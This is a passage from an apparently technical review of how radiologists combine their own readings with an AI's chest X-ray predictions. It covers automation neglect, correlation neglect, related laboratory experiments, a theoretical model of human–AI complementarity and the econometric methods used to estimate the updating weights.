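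Radiologists may also differ from the card players because they don't always know whether the AI's prediction should raise or lower their estimate. CheXpert's predictions were too high on average, so it is unclear which way a radiologist should adjust after seeing a prediction of 25%. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to generally under-react, which could make *b* much lower than in their card experiment. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* extends the idea to signals whose strength depends on several features. On this account, people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice, so *b* could change with how a hospital displays the prediction.

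Agarwal and colleagues added squared terms to the equation to check whether a curve would fit better than a straight line, and the boundary between following up and dismissing barely moved. This is limited evidence against a weight that varies with strength, because a squared term bends the curve in the same direction for positive and negative updates, whereas in Augenblick and colleagues' pattern the curve flattens at both ends.

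People may also discount information just because somebody else found it. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Learning from Others*. They asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In one condition, participants drew two sets of balls themselves. In another, a partner drew the second set and the experimenter told the participant exactly what the partner had drawn. The partner's draws were just as informative, but participants' guesses responded 86% less to them than to a second set of their own.

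Distrust is unlikely to be the main reason. In a second experiment, participants sat beside their partner and watched the partner's draws, but still responded 41% less to them than to their own. A third experiment, with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, found a smaller gap of 17%. Most participants didn't notice that they were giving their partner's draws less weight. Those who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still gave their partner's 15% less weight on average.

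The third experiment also suggests that the gap arises because people gather their own information actively. The gap was 17% when participants clicked a button to make their own draws, but only 4%, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when their draws simply appeared on the screen. A similar effect is plausible for radiologists, who search an X-ray actively but are simply shown the AI's number. Conlon and colleagues mention medical experts using AI tools as a possible example, but they tested only human partners. The gap also varied too much between their experiments to give much guidance on how large it would be for radiologists.

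The best remedy for a hospital depends on which explanation is right. Better information about the AI's accuracy could correct a wrong model of the AI, but it would do little for people who discount whatever they did not find themselves. Those people might do better if they had to take some step to get the AI's prediction, such as requesting it. If radiologists under-react to strong evidence of every kind, it might be better to have software calculate the combined probability. Researchers could start to separate the explanations by asking radiologists how often they think the AI is right, or by presenting the same prediction as a colleague's opinion.

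Most of these explanations do little to account for harm from AI predictions. If *b* stays between 0 and 1 and *d* is close to 1, radiologists waste much of the AI's information but are almost never worse off for having it. Over-reaction to weak signals is the exception, and could contribute to the harm from CheXpert's uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute that harm to a different mistake, in the update term rather than its weight.

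## Correlation neglect: counting shared evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray share much of their evidence. If a white patch on the lung has already made the radiologist suspicious, a high AI prediction based on the same patch partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. *Correlation neglect* means treating the two signals as independent given the true state when they overlap, and so counting the shared evidence twice.

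Agarwal and colleagues found clear signs of overlap in their data. Among patients who lacked a condition according to the specialists, radiologists who couldn't see the AI's prediction reported higher probabilities when that prediction was higher. The same was true among patients who had the condition. Radiologists and the AI may make the same mistakes. The pattern could also arise because the diagnostic standard sorts every case into yes or no, so the "no" group includes borderline X-rays that would worry any competent reader. Either way, a radiologist's own reading partly predicts what the AI will report, and a Bayesian would allow for this.

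### Two versions of the update term

The correct update term comes from patients who look the same to the radiologist. A person with correlation neglect works it out from all patients instead, which gives the *unconditional* update term. Bayes' rule lets us write both as differences in log-odds:

correct update term = log-odds given both signals − own log-odds

unconditional update term = log-odds given the AI signal alone − log-odds of the base rate

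The base rate is the share of all patients who have the condition. If the signals are conditionally independent, the two terms are equal and correlation neglect causes no error.

Suppose the base rate is 15%, or log-odds of −1.73. The radiologist sees a patch on the X-ray that raises the log-odds by 1.5, but the patient's history lowers them by 0.77, which brings them to −1, a probability of 27%. This is below the decision threshold from the previous section (log-odds of −0.69, or one third), so the radiologist dismisses the case. The AI then gives a prediction based entirely on the patch. Its unconditional update term is +1.5, but the correct update term is 0 because the radiologist has already counted the patch.

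A Bayesian would stay at 27%. A radiologist with correlation neglect, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1 adds 0.39 to the log-odds, reaches −0.61, or 35%, and follows up. About 27 of 100 such patients have the condition. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 2, following up all 100 gives a total loss of 73, compared with 54 for dismissing them all. The AI did harm even though the radiologist gave it only about a quarter of full weight. This could not happen with the same weights and no correlation neglect.

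Correlation neglect can also move a radiologist in the wrong direction. In an example with 1,000 patients, 150 have the condition. The AI is calibrated, so 40% of the patients it rates at 40% have the condition. The radiologist is also calibrated and rates 100 of the patients at 60%. The table shows how many patients in each group the AI rates at 40%.

| Radiologist's own estimate | With the condition | Without the condition | Likelihood ratio |
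| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Any other | 8 of 90 | 14 of 810 | 5.1 |
| All patients | 20 of 150 | 30 of 850 | 3.8 |

Among all patients, an AI prediction of 40% is evidence for the condition because it is well above the base rate. The unconditional update term is +1.33. Among patients whom the radiologist rates at 60%, the same prediction is evidence against the condition, because the AI would usually have given a different number if the radiologist's suspicion were right. The correct update term for these patients is −0.69, and the correct probability is 12 out of 28, or 43%. A radiologist who neglects the correlation, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, instead moves up from 60% to about 67%.

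The correct probability depends on how the AI's predictions relate to the radiologist's own, as well as on the base rate and the two opinions. If the signals were independent, the radiologist's 60% and the AI's 40% would combine to 85%. If the radiologist already knew everything behind the AI's prediction, the correct probability would be 60%, and if the AI already used everything the radiologist knew, it would be 40%.

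### Double-counting in the laboratory

Correlation neglect is easier to demonstrate when the experimenter controls how much evidence the sources share. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count shared evidence even when they have all the information they need to avoid it. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group received all four estimates, while the other received A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, which had averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively.

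In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could calculate that 10.5 was the average of 12 and 9, and recover the other estimates the same way. Averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, because computer A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The true number was 10, so participants who double-counted in this round could come closer to the truth by luck.

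Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the Bayesian answer and 1 is full correlation neglect. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In another version, participants traded assets and learned the true value after every round, but the median score with overlapping reports was still 0.69. Participants differed widely. In a fitted model with two types of participant, 17% were close to the Bayesian answer and the rest were at 0.79.

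Most participants could do the arithmetic. When the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5 instead of averaging them, nearly everyone corrected for it. When the researchers added a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, the median score with overlapping reports fell to 0.09. Participants seem to struggle mainly with noticing the overlap and thinking it through.

A similar reminder might help radiologists, but probably not as much. Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew the exact rule that produced the overlap, so they could correct for it once they thought about it. A radiologist who remembers that the AI has read the same X-ray still doesn't know how much to discount its prediction.

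Researchers have also found the error in more familiar settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) gave participants two newspaper articles with related forecasts of German economic growth, and participants again neglected the correlation. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave people pairs of investment problems that offered the same possible returns but used assets with different correlations. Standard theory predicts the same choice in both problems, but people's choices differed greatly between the two.

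In Enke and Zimmermann's model, signals are normally distributed, and people who neglect a positive correlation between them over-react. Agarwal and colleagues define "signal dependence neglect" more broadly. Their definition allows any joint distribution of the two signals, and a person can make this error alongside automation neglect or automation bias. Their statistical test, explained in a later section, favours a model with correlation neglect over models without it. Since the training did not cover the overlap between the signals, the neglect could reflect a wrong belief about the AI rather than a flaw in reasoning.

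### When the AI helps and when it hurts

For a person whose only error is correlation neglect, *b* and *d* are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues divide cases into three regions by comparing the unconditional update term with the correct one. They estimated both terms for each of their radiologists' unaided assessments, which gives the shares in the table.

| Region | How the two update terms compare | Share of assessments |
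| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps | Same sign, and the unconditional term is no larger in size | 25.1% |
| Ambiguous | Same sign, but the unconditional term is larger in size | 52.4% |
| AI hurts | Opposite signs | 22.5% |

The reasoning is the same as in the proof about automation neglect. Dividing the unconditional term by the correct term gives a ratio that works like a weight on the correct term, but it varies from case to case. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, the person moves in the right direction but not too far, so the AI cannot make the decision worse. If the ratio is negative, the person moves in the wrong direction, so any change of decision is a mistake.

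If the ratio is above 1, the person moves too far, and whether they still decide correctly depends on where they started. Suppose that the correct term is 0.5, the unconditional term is 1 and the decision threshold is again one third. A radiologist who starts at 20% wrongly follows up, just like the one with *b* = 2 in the previous section. A radiologist who starts at 27% should move to 38% and follow up. This radiologist moves to 50% instead, but still makes the right decision, and would have made the wrong one without the AI.

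Automation neglect makes the ambiguous region less dangerous, because *b* multiplies the ratio. With *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1, the AI cannot worsen a decision if the unconditional term has the right sign and is less than about 3.8 times the correct term. A lower *b* shrinks an update in the wrong direction but cannot correct it.

Agarwal and colleagues show in their second proposition that, for any decision threshold and any positive *b* and *d*, there are some signals for which the AI worsens the decision of a person with correlation neglect. This happens, for example, when a radiologist starts just below the threshold, the unconditional term is large enough to push the radiologist over it, and the correct term is small enough to leave a Bayesian below it. In the example with the white patch, lowering *b* to 0.1 would prevent the mistake for a radiologist whose own log-odds were −1. But a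 radiologist who started at −0.75 would move to −0.6 and still cross the threshold.

The proposition shows that harm is possible, not that it is common. If the unconditional term is 1.5, the correct term is 0, and *d* = 1, then a radiologist with *b* = 1 makes the wrong decision whenever their unaided estimate is between about 10% and 33%. With *b* = 0.26, the range shrinks to between about 25% and 33%. How often real cases fall in that range depends on the AI and the patients, so measuring the harm from correlation neglect requires data.

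### What happens as the AI improves

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a stronger kind of harm, in which correlation neglect makes AI advice worse than no advice on average across all cases. Their paper is purely theoretical and models how the best division of work between human and AI changes as the AI becomes more capable.

In their model, the human estimates an unknown number, and the loss is the squared error. There is a large pool of cues, each equal to the true number plus independent, normally distributed noise. The human and the AI each average the cues they have. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the AI's cues are new to the human, to 1, when none are.

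The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Precision grows in proportion to the number of cues, so a more capable AI is one with more cues. τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H is the precision of the human's cues, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's cues.

A Bayesian would remove the shared cues from the AI's average and use only what is left. The human in the model instead weights the three sources by their precisions, as if no cues were shared. Writing *T* for τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected losses are:

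- Human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Human with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The human with AI would have a loss of 1/*T* if no cues were shared. The extra term appears because shared cues add the same noise to both estimates, and averaging cannot cancel it.

Amin and colleagues also prove a more general result. For squared error and several other common losses, the average benefit of showing the AI's output equals the benefit to a Bayesian minus a penalty for the distance between the human's answers and the Bayesian's. AI advice does harm on average when the penalty is larger than the Bayesian's benefit.

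How much a Bayesian benefits from an AI depends on what it adds to the human's knowledge, which can differ greatly from how useful the AI is alone. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, independently of each other. Based on either flag alone, a patient has only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83%. An AI that repeats what the doctor has already seen would add almost nothing, however accurate it was.

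The paper distinguishes four outcomes. *Augmentation* means the human does better with the AI than without it, and *impairment* means the human does worse with it. *Complementarity* means the human with the AI beats both the human alone and the AI alone. *Automation* means the AI alone beats both the human alone and the human with the AI.

If λ is below one half, any AI augments the human, however weak it is. If λ is above one half, the AI must be good enough:

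τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

For a very weak AI, the loss falls in proportion to τ_A because the human has more evidence, and rises in proportion to 2λτ_A because of the overlap. The two effects cancel when λ is one half. When λ is higher, more than half of the AI's cues are repeats, and double-counting them raises the loss by more than the new cues reduce it.

The AI alone does better than the human with the AI when

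2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) > τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)

Complementarity requires an AI that is good enough to help the human but not good enough to replace them. This is possible only if the overlap λ is below 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)). With higher overlap, showing the AI's output to the human is never the best option. The human should work alone until the AI becomes more precise than the human, and the AI should then take over.

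The table below gives the losses when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and two thirds of the AI's cues are shared. Complementarity is possible in this example because λ is below the limit of 0.75.

| AI precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Bayesian with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

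The weakest AI impairs the human, so it would be better not to show its output. The middle one gives complementarity, meaning the human and AI do better together than either does alone. The strongest one should work alone. The best arrangement changes at AI precisions of about 0.67 and 1.11. If λ were below one half, a weak AI would not impair the human. A Bayesian does best with the AI in every row, so the case for withholding the AI or replacing the human comes entirely from correlation neglect.

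### Which assumptions matter most

The human in this model neglects correlation but makes no other mistake. They know exactly how precise each source is and give the AI full weight, whereas the radiologists' estimated *b* is 0.26. If the human instead multiplies the AI's precision by *b*, a very weak AI does harm on average only if λ is above 1 − *b*/2. With *b* = 0.26, this threshold is 87%, compared with 50% at full weight. In the first row of the table, the lower weight reduces the human's loss with the AI from 0.509 to 0.489, almost as low as the Bayesian's.

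Automation neglect can therefore offset much of the harm from correlation neglect. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could make their judgements worse. In this example, raising *b* from 0.26 to 1 changes the AI's effect from helpful to harmful.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This depends on λ staying the same as the AI improves. They justify a constant λ by assuming that the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, so it picks up new and shared cues in steady proportions. But a fixed pool also limits how precise the AI can get. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are 1 and λ is 0.45, so automation becomes best at an AI precision of about 1.55. If all the cues available to the AI have a combined precision of only 1.2, it never reaches that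 point, and the human with the AI remains the best option.

This could happen wherever experts know things the AI isn't given. Giving the AI a new kind of data, such as patients' clinical histories, would raise the limit but also change λ. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that λ can change in this way, or when people change how they work.

The model's squared-error loss also penalises every error in the human's estimate, while a radiologist's error affects the patient only if it changes a decision. The model leaves out the cost of the human's time, and including it would favour automation. It also assumes that the AI combines its cues perfectly with the base rate, which CheXpert, with its inflated predictions, did not. The thresholds are therefore more useful as a guide to how overlap and capability interact than as numbers for a hospital to apply.

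Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what humans miss instead of what humans already know, which would reduce the overlap. They also call on researchers to measure λ in real settings. Agarwal and colleagues do not need a single number for the overlap, because they estimate the correct update term separately for each case.

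## How the model is estimated from experts' reports

For each case, Agarwal and colleagues need three numbers: what the radiologist reported with the AI, what the same radiologist reported without it, and the update term. They link these with Grether's equation, adding an error term for everything the equation leaves out.

The radiologists supplied two of the numbers themselves. The researchers have to estimate the update term, and this takes most of the work.

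### The two reports

The researchers match each report a radiologist made with the AI to the same radiologist's report on the same patient without it. The 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3 produced 11,420 pairs for the two main findings.

A reported probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, which a regression cannot use. The researchers therefore raise every probability below 5% to 5% and lower every probability above 95% to 95%, which keeps the log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94. As a result, a radiologist who moves from 1% to 4% after seeing the AI's prediction counts as not having moved, even though the odds have roughly quadrupled. Many reports are probably this low because most patients don't have these conditions, so ignoring these changes could make the estimate of *b* too low.

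### From densities to odds

The update term compares how often the AI gives a certain prediction to patients with and without the condition, among patients who look the same to the radiologist. This would be very hard to estimate directly because CheXpert can output any probability, so few patients share exactly the same prediction. The researchers would have to estimate two full distributions of predictions, one for patients with the condition and one for patients without it, at every level of the radiologist's suspicion. They have only 324 patients, and each finding is present in only about 50.

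By Bayes' rule, the update term also equals the log-odds given both signals minus the radiologist's own log-odds, and this difference is easier to estimate. In the background section's example, an AI report of 60% had a likelihood ratio of 6. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of the 50 patients with that prediction, 30 had the condition, so their odds were 1.5. The odds among all patients were 0.25, and 1.5 divided by 0.25 is 6.

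The researchers therefore only need to estimate the Bayesian benchmark, which is the probability that a patient with a given pair of signals has the condition. They already have the expert's own log-odds from the unaided report. Estimating the benchmark means predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few inputs, which is a standard problem in machine learning.

### Predicting the diagnostic standard from both signals

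Agarwal and colleagues use *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the AI's prediction is above 35% and then whether the radiologist's report is above 20%. A single small tree predicts badly. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model can capture complicated patterns that the researchers didn't specify in advance, such as the AI's prediction mattering more when the radiologist is unsure.

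The researchers fit models that predict the diagnostic standard from the AI's prediction, the radiologist's unaided report, and the radiologist's identity, since a report of 30% may mean different things from different people. They fit separate models for each finding, and for reports made with and without the clinical history. Each model has 7,625 observations, but these come from at most 324 patients, so the models could easily overfit to individual patients.

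To guard against this, the researchers use 20-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into 20 parts, fit the trees on 19 and predict the remaining one, repeating this until every case has a prediction. They keep all the reads of a patient in the same part because the AI's prediction for a patient is the same no matter who reads the X-ray. If some reads of a patient with a prediction of 37.2% were in the training data, the trees could use that number to identify the patient's other reads and return the answer from the training data.

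The researchers also impose *monotonicity*, which means that raising an input probability can never lower the predicted probability. This prevents the trees from fitting some chance patterns. The requirement is natural for the AI's and the radiologist's probabilities for the finding in question, but less so in the version of the model that also uses reports on the patient's other findings, because one finding can explain away the evidence for another. For example, a bright shape is less likely to be an opacity if the radiologist is sure it is a pacemaker.

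Some overfitting may remain, because the researchers used the same 20 parts to choose the trees' settings and to make the final predictions. They acknowledge this, and say that paying radiologists for a separate test set would be too expensive. Their November 2025 version used a random forest, which averages many trees instead of adding them in sequence. The main estimates of *b* and *d* were almost the same, which is reassuring.

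For a radiologist with correlation neglect, the researchers use the unconditional update term from the previous section, which needs only the AI's prediction and the base rate. If 25% of patients with an AI prediction of 40% have the condition, and the base rate is 15%, the update term is 0.64. A radiologist who took the 40% as the true probability would calculate 1.33 instead. If this radiologist gave that larger term a weight of 0.26, the estimated *b* would be 0.54, so *b* can overstate the weight when a radiologist trusts the AI's numbers too much.

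### Using other radiologists to remove noise

Radiologists do not always give the same answer when they reread an X-ray. The unaided report is therefore a noisy measure of what the radiologist thought when reading the case again with the AI. This noise pulls a regression weight toward zero. If *d* is really 1 and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the radiologist's true log-odds, a regression on the log-odds from the unaided report alone would give 0.8.

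The usual remedy is an *instrument*, a variable related to the noisy measure but not to its noise. Agarwal and colleagues use the reports of other radiologists who read the same case. If these radiologists also find an X-ray suspicious, the first radiologist's suspicion probably reflects something in the image, while a slip of the slider would not show up in the others' reports. In effect, the method estimates the weights only from the part of each radiologist's log-odds that the instruments can predict.

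The five instruments are the AI's log-odds, the colleagues' average log-odds, two versions of their average update term, and a constant. An instrument that barely predicts the noisy measure would give unreliable estimates, so a common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be at least 10. Here the F-statistics are all above 100. The researchers report that correcting for noise changes the size of the estimates but not the qualitative findings.

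The instruments must also be unrelated to the error in the equation, meaning that colleagues' reports cannot help to predict the radiologist's final report in any other way. This condition could fail if a radiologist misses a faint nodule at first and notices it when rereading the case with the AI. Colleagues who saw the nodule would have given high reports, so the colleagues' average would predict the radiologist's change of mind, even though the AI did not cause it.

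The trees' predictions also contain errors, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that these do not pull *b* toward zero, because they are *Berkson errors*. With ordinary measurement error, the recorded value varies around the true one, as in a blood test, whereas with Berkson error the true value varies around the recorded one. For example, tablets labelled 10 mg may contain amounts that vary around 10 mg, but a regression on the labelled dose still gives the right average effect per milligram. Similarly, if the trees predict 10% for a group of patients, the correct probabilities for those patients may vary around 10%.

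The argument is approximate because the equation uses log-odds. If the right prediction is 5% for half of those patients and 15% for the other half, their log-odds average −2.34, while a prediction of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. This gap is small, and overfitting is probably the greater concern.

### Estimating the weights and choosing a model

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the weights *b* and *d* with the *generalized method of moments* (GMM), which economists often use when they have more instruments than unknowns. If the model is right, the error is unrelated to each instrument, so the average of the error times the instrument should be zero. Five instruments give five conditions, and two weights cannot satisfy all five exactly in a finite sample. The GMM estimates are the values of *b* and *d* that minimise a weighted sum of the squared violations. The *J-statistic* measures how large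 the remaining violations are, so a lower value means a better fit.

The researchers compare three models, which differ only in the update term. In the neglect model, radiologists ignore the overlap between the signals. In the single-finding model, they account for it correctly using the AI's prediction and their own report for the finding in question. In the all-findings model, they also use the AI's and their own probabilities for the patient's other findings. None of these models is a special case of another, so the researchers cannot compare them by testing whether an extra parameter is zero. Instead, they use the *Rivers–Vuong test*, which tests the hypothesis that two models fit equally well. It divides the difference in fit by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis if the result is too large to attribute to chance.

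*Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) explains what such a test can establish when economists use prices to infer whether, for example, manufacturers or shops set the retail price of yogurt. A test of a single model checks whether the data contradict it, and with enough data they will contradict almost any simplified model. The Rivers–Vuong test checks only which of two models is closer to the truth. It can never reject both, so the model it favors may still be wrong.

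The table shows the J-statistics. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the main comparison for all findings that have AI predictions, and again after recalibrating the unaided reports to match observed frequencies.

| Model | Main version | All findings with AI predictions | Recalibrated reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect | 3.3 | 7.4 | 93 |
| Single-finding | 32.2 | 31.8 | 551 |
| All-findings | 29.3 | 32.6 | 420 |

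The neglect model outperforms the other two in every version, with p-values below 0.01. In the main version, the other two models do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.32). The researchers did not preregister this analysis, which makes the agreement across versions more valuable.

The neglect model fits the recalibrated data better than its rivals, but it still clearly fails to describe them. Its J-statistic is 93, while a correct model with five conditions and two weights would usually have one below about 7.8. This cutoff is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the conditions are weighted in the statistically ideal way for that model, but 93 is far enough above it to reject the neglect model.

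The weighting of the conditions also affects the comparison between models. In 2025, the researchers used weights estimated in a first step. To compare all three models on the same basis, they now use a single set of weights, calculated from the errors that a perfect Bayesian's weights would leave. They also tried *empirical likelihood*, which needs no such weights. This method adjusts how much each observation counts until the conditions hold exactly, and the model that needs the least adjustment is selected. That was also the neglect model.

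Lee (2018), in *Asymptotic Refinements of a Misspecification-Robust Bootstrap for Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, explains that when a model fits badly, so that no parameter values satisfy all its conditions, the estimates depend on how the researcher weighted the conditions, and the usual standard errors are wrong. For example, the all-findings model's *b* falls from 0.53 with GMM to about zero with empirical likelihood, while the neglect model's weights are the same with both methods.

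### How far the test can detect neglect

The two weights are free to vary, so one model can imitate another. Suppose the two signals are equally accurate, normally distributed with the same spread among patients with and without the condition, and have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The correct update term is then two thirds of the unconditional one, minus one third of the gap between the own log-odds and those of the base rate. With a base rate of 15%, consider two radiologists:

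- One neglects the correlation and has *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.
- The other allows for it correctly and has *b* = 0.39 and *d* = 1.01.

The two radiologists' reports would be identical except that the careful one's log-odds would always be 0.23 lower. The test could therefore tell them apart only by how high their reports are overall. The actual radiologists' reports are too high on average, which would favour the neglect model whether or not they neglect anything.

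Real signals are not exactly normal, and the trees can detect differences that this example rules out, so the actual test can use more information than the example provides. Agarwal and colleagues' equation has no constant to absorb a general tendency to report high probabilities. The November 2025 version mentions a constant, although its table of estimates does not list one, and it also ranks the neglect model first. Reporting the test with and without a constant would show how much the result depends on including it.

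The researchers also compare only complete neglect of the overlap with full allowance for it. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the median participant was about two thirds of the way to complete neglect. An equation with both update terms would include the neglect and single-finding models as special cases and could estimate how much of the overlap radiologists ignore. The test also doesn't evaluate models outside the comparison. Kovach and colleagues also found automation neglect when they fitted Grether's equation in their own study, but they compare the equation with other accounts of updating. When they re-analysed the radiologists' data, they found suggestive evidence of two other patterns in how people update. A later section covers these accounts.

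### What the reports must capture

The correct update term depends on everything the radiologist saw, but the trees' only information about that comes from the radiologist's reports. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that, given the true state and the probabilities the radiologist reported for the patient's findings, the AI signal is independent of whatever else the radiologist saw. This means the reports must capture all the evidence that the radiologist shares with the AI.

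The researchers also estimate a version of the model that uses radiologists' reports on all findings. The report on one finding would be enough if a radiologist's evidence amounted to a single degree of suspicion, but radiologists see more than that.

The assumption can fail if radiologists use the slider coarsely. Suppose a radiologist reports 5% both for patients with clear lungs and for patients with a faint haze that the radiologist noticed but thought was probably harmless. If pressed, the radiologist would correctly say 2% for the clear lungs and 10% for the haze. The AI responds only to the haze, and predicts 5% for the clear lungs and 30% for the hazy ones.

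Among patients with a report of 5% and an AI prediction of 30%, 10% have the condition. The estimated update term is therefore +0.75, the difference between the log-odds of 10% and 5%. But the radiologist has already taken the haze into account, so the AI adds nothing and the correct update is zero. A radiologist who leaves the slider at 5% will appear to have ignored useful evidence. This error in the update term makes *b* too low and exaggerates automation neglect. Random noise in the unaided reports has a similar effect on the trees, and the instruments do not fix it because they correct the equation, not the trees' inputs.

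In other cases, the errors go in both directions. Suppose a radiologist reports 30% for one patient because of a patch on the X-ray and 30% for another because of a fever, and the AI predicts 50% for both. The AI's prediction mostly reflects evidence the radiologist has already used for the patient with the patch, but it adds new evidence for the patient with the fever. The trees assign both patients the same average update, which is too large for the first patient and too small for the second. These errors may have little effect on the average weight, but the model would misclassify cases in which the AI should help or hurt.

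The neglect model does not need this assumption because its update term does not use the radiologist's report, so these problems do not affect its estimate of *b*. However, they can affect the Bayesian benchmark, the shares of cases in the three regions of the previous section, and the comparison between models. Errors in estimating the correct update term make the models that use it fit worse, which favours the neglect model.

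### Other threats

**Memory.** If radiologists in design 2 remembered the AI's prediction from an earlier session, their "unaided" reports would partly reflect it. They would then seem to move less when they saw it again, and the estimate of *b* would be too low. The washout check described earlier found no sign of this. In design 3, the AI cannot have affected the unaided reports, but the radiologists gave both reports in a single session. Some may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it to be consistent, which would also lower the estimate of *b*. Estimating the weights separately for each design would help, since the designs have different weaknesses.

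The equation treats the unaided report as a correct probability. Suppose a radiologist says 40% for patients of whom only 20% have the condition, and the AI provides no information. The trees still predict 20%, so the estimated update term is −0.98, and a radiologist who rightly ignores the AI seems to neglect it. This affects only the models that allow for the overlap, which is another reason they might do worse in the comparison.

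Agarwal and colleagues respond with the recalibrated version in the table, where the neglect model still fits best. But they describe recalibrating only the log-odds from the report made without the AI. If the report made with the AI is left unchanged, and recalibration turns 40% into 20%, a radiologist who says 40% both times appears to have moved from 20% to 40%. This mismatch may be why all three models fit so much worse after recalibration. Recalibrating both reports would be a fairer check.

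The standard that the trees learn to predict is the judgement of five specialists who looked at the same X-rays as the radiologists. If specialists and radiologists share a habit of calling harmless haze an opacity, and the AI does not, the AI will seem less informative than it is, and the update terms will be too small. Since *b* measures how far radiologists moved relative to the update term, it will be too high, and the true automation neglect will be worse than estimated. The checks with alternative standards discussed earlier cover the effects of AI assistance but not the estimates of *b* and *d*.

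The standard errors for *b* and *d* allow for similarities between reports by the same radiologist, but not between reports on the same patient. The researchers allow for both when they estimate the average effects of AI. If the trees misjudge a patient, the mistake affects every radiologist who read that patient's X-ray, so the standard errors for *b* and *d* are probably too small.

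## The estimated weights and how they vary

Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's equation to 11,420 pairs of reports, with a different update term in each of their three models. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | What radiologists allow for | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect | No overlap between the signals | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 |
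| Single-finding | Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) | 32.22 |
| All-findings | Overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.02 (0.01) | 29.27 |

A radiologist who updated perfectly would have weights of 1 in the all-findings model. The estimate of *b* in that model is more than nine standard errors below 1, so the data reject perfect updating. The estimate of *b* is also far below that of *d* in all three models. If we take the reported probabilities at face value, the radiologists show automation neglect whether or not they allow for the overlap.

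The estimates mostly describe the 33 VinMec radiologists, who supplied 69% of the pairs. They were in design 2, where each radiologist read every patient four times and supplied 240 pairs, while those in design 3 supplied 100 each. The weights might be different in another healthcare system.

### What a weight of 0.26 means in practice

The weight *b* applies to the update term, so a *b* of 0.26 means that radiologists raise the AI's likelihood ratio to the power of 0.26. Evidence that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only 1.6, and evidence that should multiply them by 20 multiplies them by 2.2. This is different from moving 26% of the way toward the AI's prediction.

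The next table shows the effect on a radiologist who puts the probability at 20% unaided. For simplicity, it assumes that the signals don't overlap.

| What the AI's evidence should do to the odds | Bayesian's answer | Answer with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply them by 20 | 83% | 39% |
| Multiply them by 6 | 60% | 32% |
| Multiply them by 2 | 33% | 26% |
| Leave them unchanged | 20% | 23% |
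| Divide them by 2 | 11% | 20% |
| Divide them by 6 | 4% | 16% |

The radiologist under-reacts in both directions. A *d* below 1 also pulls the estimate up slightly, because it moves any low probability toward 50%. When the AI's evidence should halve the odds, this pull cancels the radiologist's weak response and the estimate stays at 20%.

### What the tests reject and what they leave open

The neglect model fits significantly better than each of the other two models in Rivers–Vuong tests (p < 0.001 in both cases). The tests don't show whether radiologists neglect the overlap completely or only partly, or whether the cause is bad reasoning or a wrong belief about the AI.

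Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether each model reproduces the effects of AI assistance. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who didn't. The neglect model predicts this rise, while the all-findings model and the Bayesian benchmark predict a fall.

This rise counts against the two models that predict a fall, but other behaviour could also produce it. Most radiologists start from a low probability, so most would report a higher number if they simply moved part of the way toward a prediction of 40%. The next section compares rules of this kind.

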